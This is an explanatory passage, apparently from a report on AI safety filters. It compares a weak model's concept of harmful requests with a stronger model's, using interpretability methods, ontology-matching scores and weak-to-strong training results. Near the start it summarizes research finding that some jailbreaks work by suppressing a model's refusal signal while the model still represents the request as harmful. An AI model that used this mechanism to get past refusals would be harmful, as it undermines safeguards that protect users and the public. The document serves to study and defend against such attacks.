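Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. They collected harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, and compared the activations at two points in the text. Activations at the end of the user's request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the standard text that follows it, just before the reply, grouped by whether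 the model would refuse. Shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction made models judge harmless requests to be harmful, whereas shifting them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing that judgement. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, worked by weakening the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

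So a search for the strong model's concept of harm can easily find its tendency to refuse instead. A chat model usually refuses the requests in group A and answers those in group D, so these obvious cases can't distinguish the two. Harmless requests from group B that the model refuses can distinguish them, and so can harmful requests that it answers. If developers trained the strong model with help from a guard model like the weak one, the strong model's refusals may even fit the weak labels better than its representation of harm does.

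### Features that split, combine and appear

Probes can find only the concepts that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder works without labels. It approximates the activations *x* as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

*x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ*

Each *dᵢ* is the direction of one feature, *fᵢ* is how active the feature is on this input, and *b* is a fixed offset. Training reduces the error of the approximation, while a penalty on activity keeps nearly all the *fᵢ* at zero. People work out what a feature means by reading the inputs that activate it.

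The concepts in a dictionary depend on its size, *m*, which the researcher chooses. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Their method, called stitching, adds a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checks whether the approximation improves. If it does, the feature is *novel*, meaning it carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the approximation gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which is now counted twice. They fix this by replacing the similar features in the smaller dictionary with the whole group of related features from the larger one. Testing every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 they treated a feature as novel if its cosine similarity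 to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

Some coarse features split in larger dictionaries. A feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain text, becomes separate features for its letters, its digits and ordinary text encoded in it. Larger dictionaries also have new features. In an earlier study, one had features for individual chemical elements that a smaller dictionary didn't represent.

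Other features in the larger dictionaries each resemble several coarse features because they combine them. Suppose dangerous requests concern weapons, drugs or malware, and ask how to make, buy or hide them. Six features, one for each subject and one for each action, can describe every request, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can instead have nine, such as "making weapons" and "hiding drugs", with only one active at a time. Training penalizes feature activity, so it favors the combined features. To test for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It decomposed a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled features from smaller dictionaries, so a finer feature isn't necessarily more basic.

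These patterns usefully illustrate how a weak and a strong model might divide harm. "Sounds dangerous" would split into groups A and B, while group C would be novel, with no coarse counterpart. But Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries of the same model's activations, so they could compare features directly by cosine similarity. Two different models have different coordinates, so comparing their features requires some way of translating between them. A small dictionary may also have too few features to capture a distinction that the model itself makes. The weak model in the example, however, misses group C because it can't distinguish those requests from harmless ones, which no dictionary could fix.

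### Why features split

A feature might split because the model has finer concepts, or because the sparse dictionary method favors narrow ones. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, argues that the method is enough to explain the split. Suppose an input activates two features at right angles, each with strength 1. The usual penalty adds the strengths, for a total of 2. A single feature along the diagonal gives the same activations with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Adding the combined feature therefore lowers the penalty whenever the dictionary has room. If the dictionary is large enough, an optimal solution can have a separate feature for every input.

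A feature for a broad concept is especially unstable alongside a feature for a narrower concept within it. Every labrador is a dog, so a "labrador" feature would be active only when a "dog" feature was too, and Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary can't contain that pair. The "dog" feature may split into features for individual breeds, or it may remain but stop responding to labradors, an effect called absorption. In a harm filter, a feature that looks like "dangerous request" could therefore be inactive on exactly those kinds of dangerous request that have their own features.

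Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more hopeful about finding a model's real units. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most *K* directions from one fixed list of "atoms". They prove that if the inputs cover enough combinations of atoms, no other list can reproduce the vectors exactly with a smaller *K*, and any shorter list must use at least twice as many directions on some inputs. A dictionary that is too small should then recover the most common atoms, and larger dictionaries should add rarer ones.

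The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a close match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and then came back. For example, a feature for words beginning with "a" detected them less well in medium-sized dictionaries but recovered in the largest. This drop went away when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use more features at once, which suggests that much of the splitting came from limiting that number too strictly.

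The two theories conflict less than they seem to, because their autoencoders limit activity differently. Dorrell's penalty grows with total activity, so it is higher for two features than for one merged feature. Peng and colleagues instead cap the number of features active on each input, so a broad feature and a narrow one can both be active without extra penalty while the input stays under the cap. Even then, the directions for a broad concept and a narrow one inside it aren't unique, since part of one can be moved into the other without changing which inputs activate each feature. So even in the theory most favourable to real units, the rule for when a feature activates is better defined than the feature's direction.

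Even if the theory is right, dictionaries may be slow to find a feature for the kind of harm in group C, because they recover common atoms first and such requests are presumably very rare in ordinary text. A dictionary might have stable features for food, potatoes and hash browns long before it has one for innocent-looking questions that help a poisoner. Also, nobody has shown that the results for embedding models carry over to a chat model's representation of harm.

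### The case for single neurons

In late 2026, several groups argued that researchers may not need a learned dictionary. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number from the model's current state, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the state. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting neurons one at a time because many respond to several apparently unrelated things.

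In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this was mostly a mistake. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and the remaining 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Apparent mixtures often turned out to be a single concept that had broadened. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself".

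The essay also contains evidence from models of different sizes, which is closer to the weak-and-strong case than evidence from dictionaries of one model. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, and in the larger ones it was replaced by neurons for specific cars. If harm splits in the same way, a weak model's single concept would correspond to several finer ones in a strong model. But the differences between cars are visible in any photograph, while group C is hard because its requests look harmless.

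Other work supports parts of this case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who are Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire, reached similar conclusions in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

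In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B helps produce the word "John" in answers about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one job if we count by its output but at least two if we count by the subjects that activate it, and a developer who cares about hacking would want to distinguish those subjects.

A concept can also be spread across many neurons, even when each neuron has only one job. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they selected neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained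 classifier can combine information from across the model, which may be necessary for detecting harm.

Larger models also use more neurons at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave their predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Some of the extra neurons may represent finer concepts, and others may just do more computation on the same concepts.

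The right unit may differ between parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the running state shared by a model's layers to hold more features than it has dimensions, but does not expect this of the model's neurons. If so, a learned dictionary would still be useful for the shared state, even if neurons were the better unit inside the layers.

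### Counting a model's concepts

The number of concepts of harm the strong model has therefore depends on how we count them. Take the 55 topics and the four meanings of harm from the start of this section. A dictionary needs 59 features if it keeps topic and meaning separate, and 220 if it has one for every combination, but both versions can describe the same distinctions between requests. A researcher who uses a larger dictionary, a stricter penalty or a different idea of what counts as one job will get another number from the same model.

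It is much better to ask whether the model draws a *particular* distinction. The filter depends on whether anything inside the model separates A from B, and C from the harmless requests that resemble it. We can test that with clean labels on those requests, whether the distinction lies in one neuron, a dictionary feature or a combination of fifty.

The number of concepts still affects how hard it is to find the right combination. If we can combine concepts freely, three give eight combinations, counting the empty one, while 55 give about 36 quadrillion. Many of those 36 quadrillion will agree on every request the developer has labelled, so a finer description of the model makes a good fit easier to find but less informative.

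## Listing and scoring the candidate matches

People who combine databases often have to work out which concept in one corresponds to which concept in another. They call this ontology matching, and they have standard ways to record and score a match. An ontology is usually a document that names each concept and states how it relates to the others. A neural network contains no such document, but part of the method still works if both models can classify the same requests.

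### The form of a match

A proposed match, or correspondence, has four parts in the definition that Osman, Pileggi and Ben Yahia (2023) use in *Uncertainty in Automated Ontology Matching*. It consists of an entity from each ontology, a relation between them, and a value from 0 to 1. Here the entities are concepts. The main relations are easy to illustrate with the groups in the constructed example:

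- "Sounds dangerous" is *equivalent* to A combined with B.
- Group A is *narrower* than "sounds dangerous", which is *broader* than group A.
- Groups A and B are *disjoint*, because no request belongs to both.
- The intended concept *overlaps* with "sounds dangerous". They share group A, but each includes requests that the other leaves out.

The value is usually a matching tool's confidence that the match is right. The scores below instead measure how far two concepts cover the same cases.

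Companies already need matches of this kind for AI risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications for *The AI risk repository*. They point out that the same word may describe different problems, while different words describe the same one. A company that has sorted its tests and safeguards under one classification may then have to report on them under another. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk Atlas*, describe an IBM tool that stores links between several classifications for this purpose. One entry, which appears in IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, links a category from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to risks on IBM's own list:

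| NIST category | Close matches in IBM's list | Narrower match in IBM's list |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, violent, or hateful content | Harmful output; toxic output | Harmful code generation |

The narrower match means IBM's "harmful code generation" falls within the NIST category. The close matches are less clear. IBM lists "harmful output" and "toxic output" as separate risks, so they can't both be equivalent to the NIST category, and the entry has no numbers to show which is closer. The entry also lists a "hate" category from a third classification twice, once as a close match and once as merely related.

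People can write such links by hand or use software to propose them. IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* describes two automatic methods and calls human verification of their results essential. One method compares numerical representations of the risks' descriptions, and the other asks a language model whether two risks might be related.

### Simple and complex matches

All the links in the NIST entry are simple, meaning each connects one concept to one other. *Survey on complex ontology matching* (Thiéblin, Haemmerlé and colleagues, 2020) notes that most research has dealt with simple matches, even though they can't express many of the relations between real ontologies. A complex match has a combination of concepts on at least one side. *Towards evaluating complex ontology alignments* (Zhou, Thiéblin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from two ontologies about academic conferences. One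 has the concept "accepted paper", while the other has only "paper" and a relation "accepted by", so "accepted paper" matches a paper that somebody has accepted.

A complex match, such as "harmful is equivalent to A or B", is a single claim about a combination of concepts. Listing two simple matches instead, "harmful is equivalent to A" and "harmful is equivalent to B", would imply that A and B are the same concept. Zhou and colleagues state explicitly that a one-to-many match relates one concept to several *together*, within one correspondence.

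They also report that complex relations often make up half or more of the relations between two real ontologies. In a 2018 contest with four datasets, only two systems produced any complex matches, and on two of the datasets no system found any. A match for the weak model's "harmful" will very likely be complex, because a stronger model probably divides the same requests more finely.

### Two countries called Sudan

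Matching tools make errors when one dataset divides a subject more finely than the other, even if the subject is simple. Osman and colleagues converted pairs of public datasets about countries into ontologies and ran two leading matching tools, LogMap and AML, on them. In one pair, the first dataset has an entry for Sudan from before the country split, and the second has separate entries for Sudan and South Sudan. Both tools labeled the two entries named Sudan as equivalent, but they should have labeled both entries in the second dataset as narrower than the single entry in the first.

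The names made the mistake easy to make. A developer could make the same mistake by asking the strong model which requests are "harmful" and assuming that the word covers the same requests as it does for the weak model.

We can't correct such errors in the country data automatically by treating one ontology as the finer one and changing every doubtful "equivalent" to "narrower", because neither dataset is finer throughout. The dataset with the undivided Sudan lists the Gaza Strip and the West Bank separately, while the other has a single entry for the State of Palestine. A strong model probably makes finer distinctions than a weak one in most places, but perhaps not everywhere. A guard model trained on one company's policy might make a distinction that matters only to that company, and a far more capable model could easily lack it.

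Some correct matches were complex. For example, "Asia (except Near East)" in one dataset equals four regions in the other combined, and neither tool found this match.

The tools had more trouble when the two datasets were about the same subject. LogMap found at least 90% of the expected matches in the three pairs that covered different subjects, such as democracy and greenhouse gases. Most of the shared entries in those pairs were presumably country names. In the seven pairs on a common subject, it found between 2% and 79%. The researchers attribute this partly to the fine-grained vocabulary of closely related datasets, which leads to more near misses. Matching one concept of harm against many others is like matching datasets on the same subject.

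### Scoring a match by its cases

The Sudan error would have been easy to catch by comparing towns. The older Sudan includes every town in the newer one and many others, so the older entry must be broader. This method needs only a set of cases that both ontologies classify, so it works without names.

*A Formal Semantics for Weighted Ontology Mappings* (Atencia, Borgida and colleagues, 2012) turns the idea into a system of scores. Let the cases be the 1,000 requests. The weak model flags some of them, a candidate in the strong model covers some of them, and the two sets share a certain number. The weight of the claim "harmful is *narrower* than the candidate" is the share of flagged requests that the candidate covers, known as recall:

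*recall = shared requests / flagged requests*

The weight of "harmful is *broader* than the candidate" is the share of the candidate's requests that the weak model flags, known as precision:

*precision = shared requests / requests in the candidate*

For "harmful is *equivalent* to the candidate", the paper combines the two in the F-measure, which is their harmonic mean:

*F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

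*F* is twice the number of shared requests divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. The weight of "harmful is *disjoint* from the candidate" is 1 − *F*.

The paper illustrates the scores with ten items. In one case, the first concept contains five items, the second contains four, and they share two. Recall is 2/5, precision is 2/4 and *F* is 0.44. In another case, the first concept contains only the two shared items. Recall rises to 1 because the second concept contains all of the first, while precision stays at 0.5 and *F* rises to 0.67. Recall and precision together show which concept is broader, but *F* alone does not.

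Atencia and colleagues give each link a range, while most tools give it a single number. A low number can mean either that the tool has little evidence or that the two concepts are very different. A score of 0.3 becomes the range from 0.3 to 1 in the first case and from 0 to 0.3 in the second. Ranges also make it possible to derive some links from others. For instance, an *F* of 0.93 guarantees that precision and recall are both at least about 0.86. If every weight is 0 or 1, the system gives the same results as an established logic for unweighted links.

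Scores for single concepts don't always determine the score for a combination. In the paper's example, there are 100 professors and 100 professionals, with ten people belonging to both groups. In each group, 90% have free time, and the people without free time are exactly the ten who belong to both. So each concept scores 0.9 separately, while "professor and professional" scores 0. (The paper gives the combined score as 0.1, but it should be 0 based on its list of people.) In the constructed example, we can add up the counts because no request belongs to two groups. Features in a real network often overlap, so a developer has to count the cases again for every combination.

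### Scoring the constructed example

The weak model flags 200 of the 1,000 requests. The table lists each combination of the strong model's three concepts with its score against those flags. The last column gives its score against the intended concept, which a developer could compute only with clean labels.

| Candidate | Requests | Flagged | Recall | Precision | *F* against the flags | *F* against the intended concept |
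|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| B | 90 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| A or B ("sounds dangerous") | 210 | 190 | 0.95 | 0.90 | **0.93** | 0.65 |
| A or C (the intended concept) | 160 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.61 | **1.00** |
| B or C | 130 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| A, B or C | 250 | 190 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

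"Sounds dangerous" wins clearly, with an *F* of 0.93 against 0.61 for the intended concept. This is distortion again, and the gap is wider than when we counted matching labels, where the two candidates agreed with the weak model on 97% and 86% of requests. Most of that agreement came from the 740 unflagged requests in group D, which *F* ignores. A candidate that never flags anything would agree with the weak model on 80% of requests but have an *F* of 0. *F* is therefore more informative for a concept that applies to a minority of cases, but here it makes the wrong candidate look more convincing.

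Ranking the four candidates that include group A by the flags gives exactly the reverse of their order under the clean labels. This reversal comes from the invented numbers and won't hold in general, but it shows that a ranking by weak labels can be worse than no ranking.

Group C has an *F* of 0, so the scoring system gives the highest possible weight, 1, to the claim that innocent-looking requests for dangerous help are disjoint from "harmful". The disjointness weight also behaves oddly for narrow concepts. Suppose the strong model has a concept that covers just ten requests, and the weak model flags all ten. The concept lies wholly inside "harmful", yet *F* is only about 0.10, so the weight for "disjoint" is 0.90. A strong model may well have many such narrow concepts, and precision is a better guide to them than *F*.

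"Sounds dangerous" has higher precision and higher recall than the intended concept, so any formula that increases with both will score it higher. Atencia and colleagues would accept any such formula that equals 1 when precision and recall are both 1, and equals 0 when one is 1 and the other is 0. They suggest the product, the average and the larger of the two, although the average and the larger break the last condition.

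Group A alone has slightly higher precision than "sounds dangerous". Osman and colleagues describe a version of *F* with an adjustable weight for precision, but A would score higher on it only if precision had more than 98% of the weight.

### Why the wrong group gets in

Adding a group of requests to a candidate raises *F* when the weak model flags more than *F*/2 of the new group. Group A alone has an *F* of 0.69, so the weak model has to flag more than 34% of a new group for it to raise the score. It flags 89% of B and none of C, so adding B raises the score and adding C lowers it.

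If the weak model flagged fewer requests in group B and the group sizes stayed the same, "A or B" would still beat A as long as the model flagged at least 36 of the 90 requests, or 40%. The probes that Tsatsos tested flagged 29% to 42% of comparable prompts, so a weak model with a realistic error rate could fall above or below that threshold. The result would also depend partly on how many requests of each kind the developer collected.

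The intended concept's score also depends on the size of group C. It drops from 0.61 to 0.55 if the group has 80 requests instead of 40 and still no flags. The score for "sounds dangerous" stays at 0.93.

A developer could also insist on a simple match. Osman and colleagues discuss what to do when a tool proposes several equivalents for one concept, such as matching "student", "scholar" and "PhD student" in one ontology to "student" in another. A common solution is to keep only the match with the highest score, which here means keeping A (0.69) and deleting B (0.55). The resulting filter classifies 960 of the 1,000 requests correctly, compared with 870 for "sounds dangerous". The cruder method does better here because it can't fit the weak model's mistakes as closely, but this is partly luck. If group B had been much larger than group A, the same procedure would have kept B.

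Their other solution is to keep all the matches but change "equivalent" to "narrower", so that A and B both become kinds of harm. This correctly describes the behaviour of the weak model, which flags most of both groups, but it gives the developer no reason to leave B out of the filter.

### Scoring without group C

The score also depends on which requests are in the collection. If we remove group C, 960 requests remain, and the intended concept covers the same 120 requests as group A. Both now have an *F* of 0.69, so the intended concept's score has risen from 0.61 although neither model has changed. The match is also underdetermined, because even perfect labels on these requests wouldn't distinguish the two.

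Distortion remains, and "sounds dangerous" still scores 0.93. The combination of all three groups is now indistinguishable from it and gets the same score. A developer who looked only at the best score would see a tie between two wrong candidates.

All four candidates that include A tie at 0.92 when scored only on the obvious cases in A and D. A developer who scored just one of them might well stop searching at a score that high, so a report of an overlap score should state which kinds of request were used to compute it.

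### What a neural network lacks

The scores above need only two classifications of the same cases, so they apply to neural networks as well as to written ontologies. Much of what makes ontology matching work in practice is harder to apply to networks.

LogMap first matches concepts with similar names, then looks for further matches among their neighbours in the hierarchy. It can do this because the concepts in a written ontology already have names. A feature inside a network has only the name that researchers give it, which may be wrong or too general. They could easily give the label "harmful requests" to a feature that responds to groups A and B, and matching by name would then repeat the Sudan error.

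They also have axioms, explicit statements of how concepts relate. One classification in IBM's tool, for example, places "profanity" under "harm". If 40% of the cases in some other category count as profanity, at least 40% must count as harm, whatever cases we collect. A tool can use axioms to extend a set of matches and detect contradictions between the matches. In a network, a developer can only observe that, on the requests tested so far, one feature was active whenever another was. The next request may break the pattern. Absorption in a sparse autoencoder may even make a broad concept look disjoint from a narrower one inside it.

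Membership is also less definite than in a written ontology, where Rome either is or isn't a city. A feature has a strength, so someone has to choose a cut-off before counting anything. Lowering the cut-off makes the candidate cover more requests, so recall rises or stays the same, and precision usually falls. Two developers who score the same feature with different cut-offs can get different values of *F*, and perhaps pick different winners.

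The most important difference is that a written ontology has a fixed list of concepts, whereas the number of concepts in a network depends on how we count them. IBM's own list had 67 risks when the company wrote its guide to mappings. A tool can compare a new category with all 67, so finding no match is informative.

With enough features, some combination of them will always fit the weak model's labels well. If the strong model's features are fine enough to separate each of the 1,000 requests from all the others, some combination covers exactly the 200 requests that the weak model flagged, including the ten in group D and the 80 in group B, so its *F* is 1.00. Used as a filter, that combination repeats all of the weak model's mistakes and classifies 860 requests correctly, 100 fewer than group A would on its own.

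## Transferring the concept by training on the weaker model's labels

Instead of listing candidate concepts and scoring them, a developer can train the strong model on the weak model's labels. The developer then doesn't explicitly choose between "sounds dangerous" and the intended concept, but the trained model still ends up with one of them, or something in between.

### The procedure

Burns and colleagues turned this into an experiment by running it on tasks with known answers. It has four steps:

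1. Train a small model on examples with true labels.
2. Have the small model label a new set of examples.
3. Train the large model on those labels, and measure its accuracy against the true answers.
4. Train another copy of the large model on the true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The small model is the teacher and the large one is the student. The usual measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

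*gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)*

This measure is 0 if the student only matches its teacher, 1 if it does as well as the copy trained on true labels, and negative if it does worse than the teacher. In one of the paper's experiments, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which was 56.6% accurate. A much stronger vision model scored 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on true ones. The student therefore recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or 42%.

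In the constructed example, the weak model classifies 86% of the requests correctly. Suppose the strong model would reach 100% if trained on true labels, and that training on the weak model's labels teaches it to block only group A. It would then classify 96% of the requests correctly and recover (96 − 86) / (100 − 86), or 71%, of the gap.

That would be a very good result by the standards of this research, but the student misses every request in group C. The weak model makes 140 mistakes: 90 false alarms and 50 harmful requests it fails to flag. The student eliminates all the false alarms but only 10 of the 50 misses, so it recovers just 20% of the gap on harmful requests. A developer who considers a missed poisoning worse than a needless refusal should calculate the gap separately for harmful and harmless requests.

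### Results by task

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. They tested three kinds of task:

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as ethics and common sense | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, and often more than 50% for the largest students |
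| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, and up to about 40% or more when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never more than 20% |

The third task is the closest to recognising harm, because it also concerns people's judgements of what a chatbot should do, and it had the worst results. Developers use predictions of these judgements to train chatbots, so the paper concludes that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for models far more capable than people.

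Each task had a different remedy. For chess, it helped to train a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last and each labelling examples for the next. For chatbot replies, it helped to train the student on the text of the conversations first, without the preferences. For the language tasks, the researchers changed what the training penalised:

*penalty = (1 − α) × disagreement with the weak label + α × disagreement with the student's own firm verdict*

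The weight *α* rose to 0.75 for the largest students, so a student that was confident in its own answer could keep it even if the teacher disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this confidence term raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the research group EleutherAI repeated the work on open models, a version of the term was the only modification that showed possible signs of helping consistently.

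The confidence term needs adjusting for harm because it assumes that half of the examples should be labeled "yes", which was roughly true of the language tasks. When the proportion isn't a half, the paper suggests estimating it from the weak model's predictions. In the constructed example, that gives 20%, while the true proportion is 16%. The term also strengthens whatever concept the student already tends to use, even if that concept is "sounds dangerous".

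### Which mistakes a student drops

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studies how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% after training on labels from a teacher with 70% accuracy. It examines a possible explanation, that each model has learned things the other hasn't. The student has learned a good deal about the task before it trains on the teacher's labels, so the labels only have to show which part of that knowledge to use.

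Whether this works depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Burns and colleagues showed this by making labels wrong on purpose. When they flipped labels at random, students did much better than their labels because the mistakes had no pattern to learn. In another test, the teacher used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly and improved very little on it. When the researchers put the mistakes on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster than the mistakes of an ordinary weak model. In the most extreme test, each prompt included the weak label as somebody's opinion. Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% when the prompt didn't include the label.

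Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) formalize this in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Suppose each model gives every request a score, and treat a model's full set of scores as a single point. The distance between two points is the average squared difference between their scores. The student can reach only the points whose scores it can produce by recombining its own features, and training moves it to the one nearest the teacher.

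In the simplest case, the reachable points form a flat space, like a sheet of paper in a room, and the true answers lie somewhere on it. The shortest line from the teacher to the sheet meets it at a right angle, so the teacher, the student and the true answers form a right-angled triangle. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

*student's error = teacher's error − misfit*

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the teacher's scores and the trained student's. So the student improves on its teacher by exactly the amount that it fails to imitate it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe the same result as a filter: the student inherits the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and drops the rest.

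If the reachable set is only *convex*, meaning that it contains every average of two of its points, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit. Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit in experiments on artificial and real data. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to the penalty normally used to train classifiers. Convexity holds when developers train only a model's last layer, as they often do, but usually fails when they train the whole network.

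### What a finer student learns

To apply the formula to the constructed example, suppose that the student scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks those that score above 0.5. Suppose also that it can distinguish the four groups but not the requests within a group. The score that best fits the weak labels for each group is then the share of its requests that the weak model flagged, which is 0.92 for A, 0.89 for B, 0 for C and 0.01 for D.

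The teacher gets 140 of its 1,000 verdicts wrong, so its error is 0.14. The misfit is 0.028, so the student's error is 0.112. The student makes fewer errors than its teacher, as the theorem requires, but it has learned the concept "sounds dangerous", so it blocks groups A and B and lets C through.

Students that make fewer distinctions do better:

| What the student can tell apart | Misfit | Student's error | Groups it blocks | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
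|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 0.028 | 0.112 | A and B | 87% | 7% |
| A from everything else | 0.090 | 0.042 | A | 96% | 71% |
| Harmful (A and C) from harmless (B and D) | 0.115 | 0.025 | A and C | 100% | 100% |

The student in the last row can't treat B differently from D, or A differently from C. The 80 flagged requests in B therefore have little effect among 840 harmless ones. The weak model flags 110 of the 160 requests in A and C, so the student gives all 160 a score of 0.69 and blocks them, including the 40 that the weak model never caught.

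The student in the first row could represent the intended concept, but it can also represent the teacher's mistakes about B and C, and training on the teacher's labels rewards it for doing so. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds a similar effect in a mathematical model of training. The student filters out the teacher's random errors, but the teacher's blind spots limit how well it can do, because it discards useful information to match the teacher. In the first row, the student has a separate category for group C and has learned to score it 0.

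The middle student can't represent the intended concept, so the simple formula doesn't apply. For flat spaces, Li and Cai give a more general version, in which the gain is the error that the student drops minus the error it would have even with perfect labels. Here the gain is 0.136 − 0.038 = 0.098, which reduces the error from 0.14 to 0.042. They also prove that a developer can't predict how good the student will be from the size of the teacher's error alone. The table illustrates this, since all three students had the same teacher.

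A capable language model can surely tell all four groups apart, but it may not end up in the first row, because developers train on limited data for a limited time and a student learns some distinctions sooner than others. Burns and colleagues call distinctions that are easy to elicit *salient*. If the intended concept is more salient to the strong model than "sounds dangerous", brief training might produce something like the last row.

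Their experiments give some support to this idea. Larger students repeated fewer of their teachers' mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as the student began to learn the teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but the researchers needed the true answers to find that moment.

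The authors also warn that future models may be much better at imitating people than their students were at imitating small models. More training on the same labels would not solve this. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that a student rewarded for matching its teacher scores best by copying the teacher or something derived from it. It proposes guiding the student with the *change* in the weak model during the weak model's own training, so the student doesn't have to match the weak model's outputs. This would help with harm only if that training moved the weak model towards the intended concept. If the weak model learned to flag alarming words instead, the change would be in the wrong direction for group B.

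Training a strong model on weak labels can make the right concept easier to find inside it, even if the model's answers are wrong. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes with true labels on a selection of language tasks. The probes averaged 72% accuracy on strong models before any training on weak labels and 78% after it. Training the whole model on true labels gave 82%. A developer with some true labels may therefore do better to train the model on weak labels and then use the true labels to train a probe than to rely on the trained model's own answers.

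### Weak labels as hints about a concept

If the strong model already has the right concept, the labels need only indicate which one it is. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, build their account on this idea. They describe the strong model as a mixture of many possible ways of answering:

*P(answer | question) = Σₖ P(concept k) · P(answer | question, k)*

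The developer wants to move all the probability to one concept, *k\**. The weak model uses the right concept but answers badly, so the strong model should learn from the weak model which concept to use and keep its own, better way of applying it.

One example is teaching a chatbot to talk like a pirate. The weak model, Falcon 7B, said in pirate dialect that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. The style was right, but the answer was wrong, because Paul Newman played the role. After training on such answers, GPT-3.5 picked up the style and became worse at ordinary tasks. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", it replied in dialect and gave no rhymes, although the original model answered correctly.

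The paper proves that this is a general problem in a simplified version of the framework. Developers usually keep a student fairly close to the original model while they train it. If *η* is how strongly they do this, the student's average squared error is at least

*(1 / (1 + η))² × (weak model's squared error) + (η / (1 + η))² × (original model's squared error)*

plus a further term that is never negative. With *η* at zero, the student inherits the weak model's whole error. As *η* grows, it inherits more of the original model's error, which here means not talking like a pirate. No setting removes both. Charikar and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion because they assume that the student can't represent some of the teacher's error.

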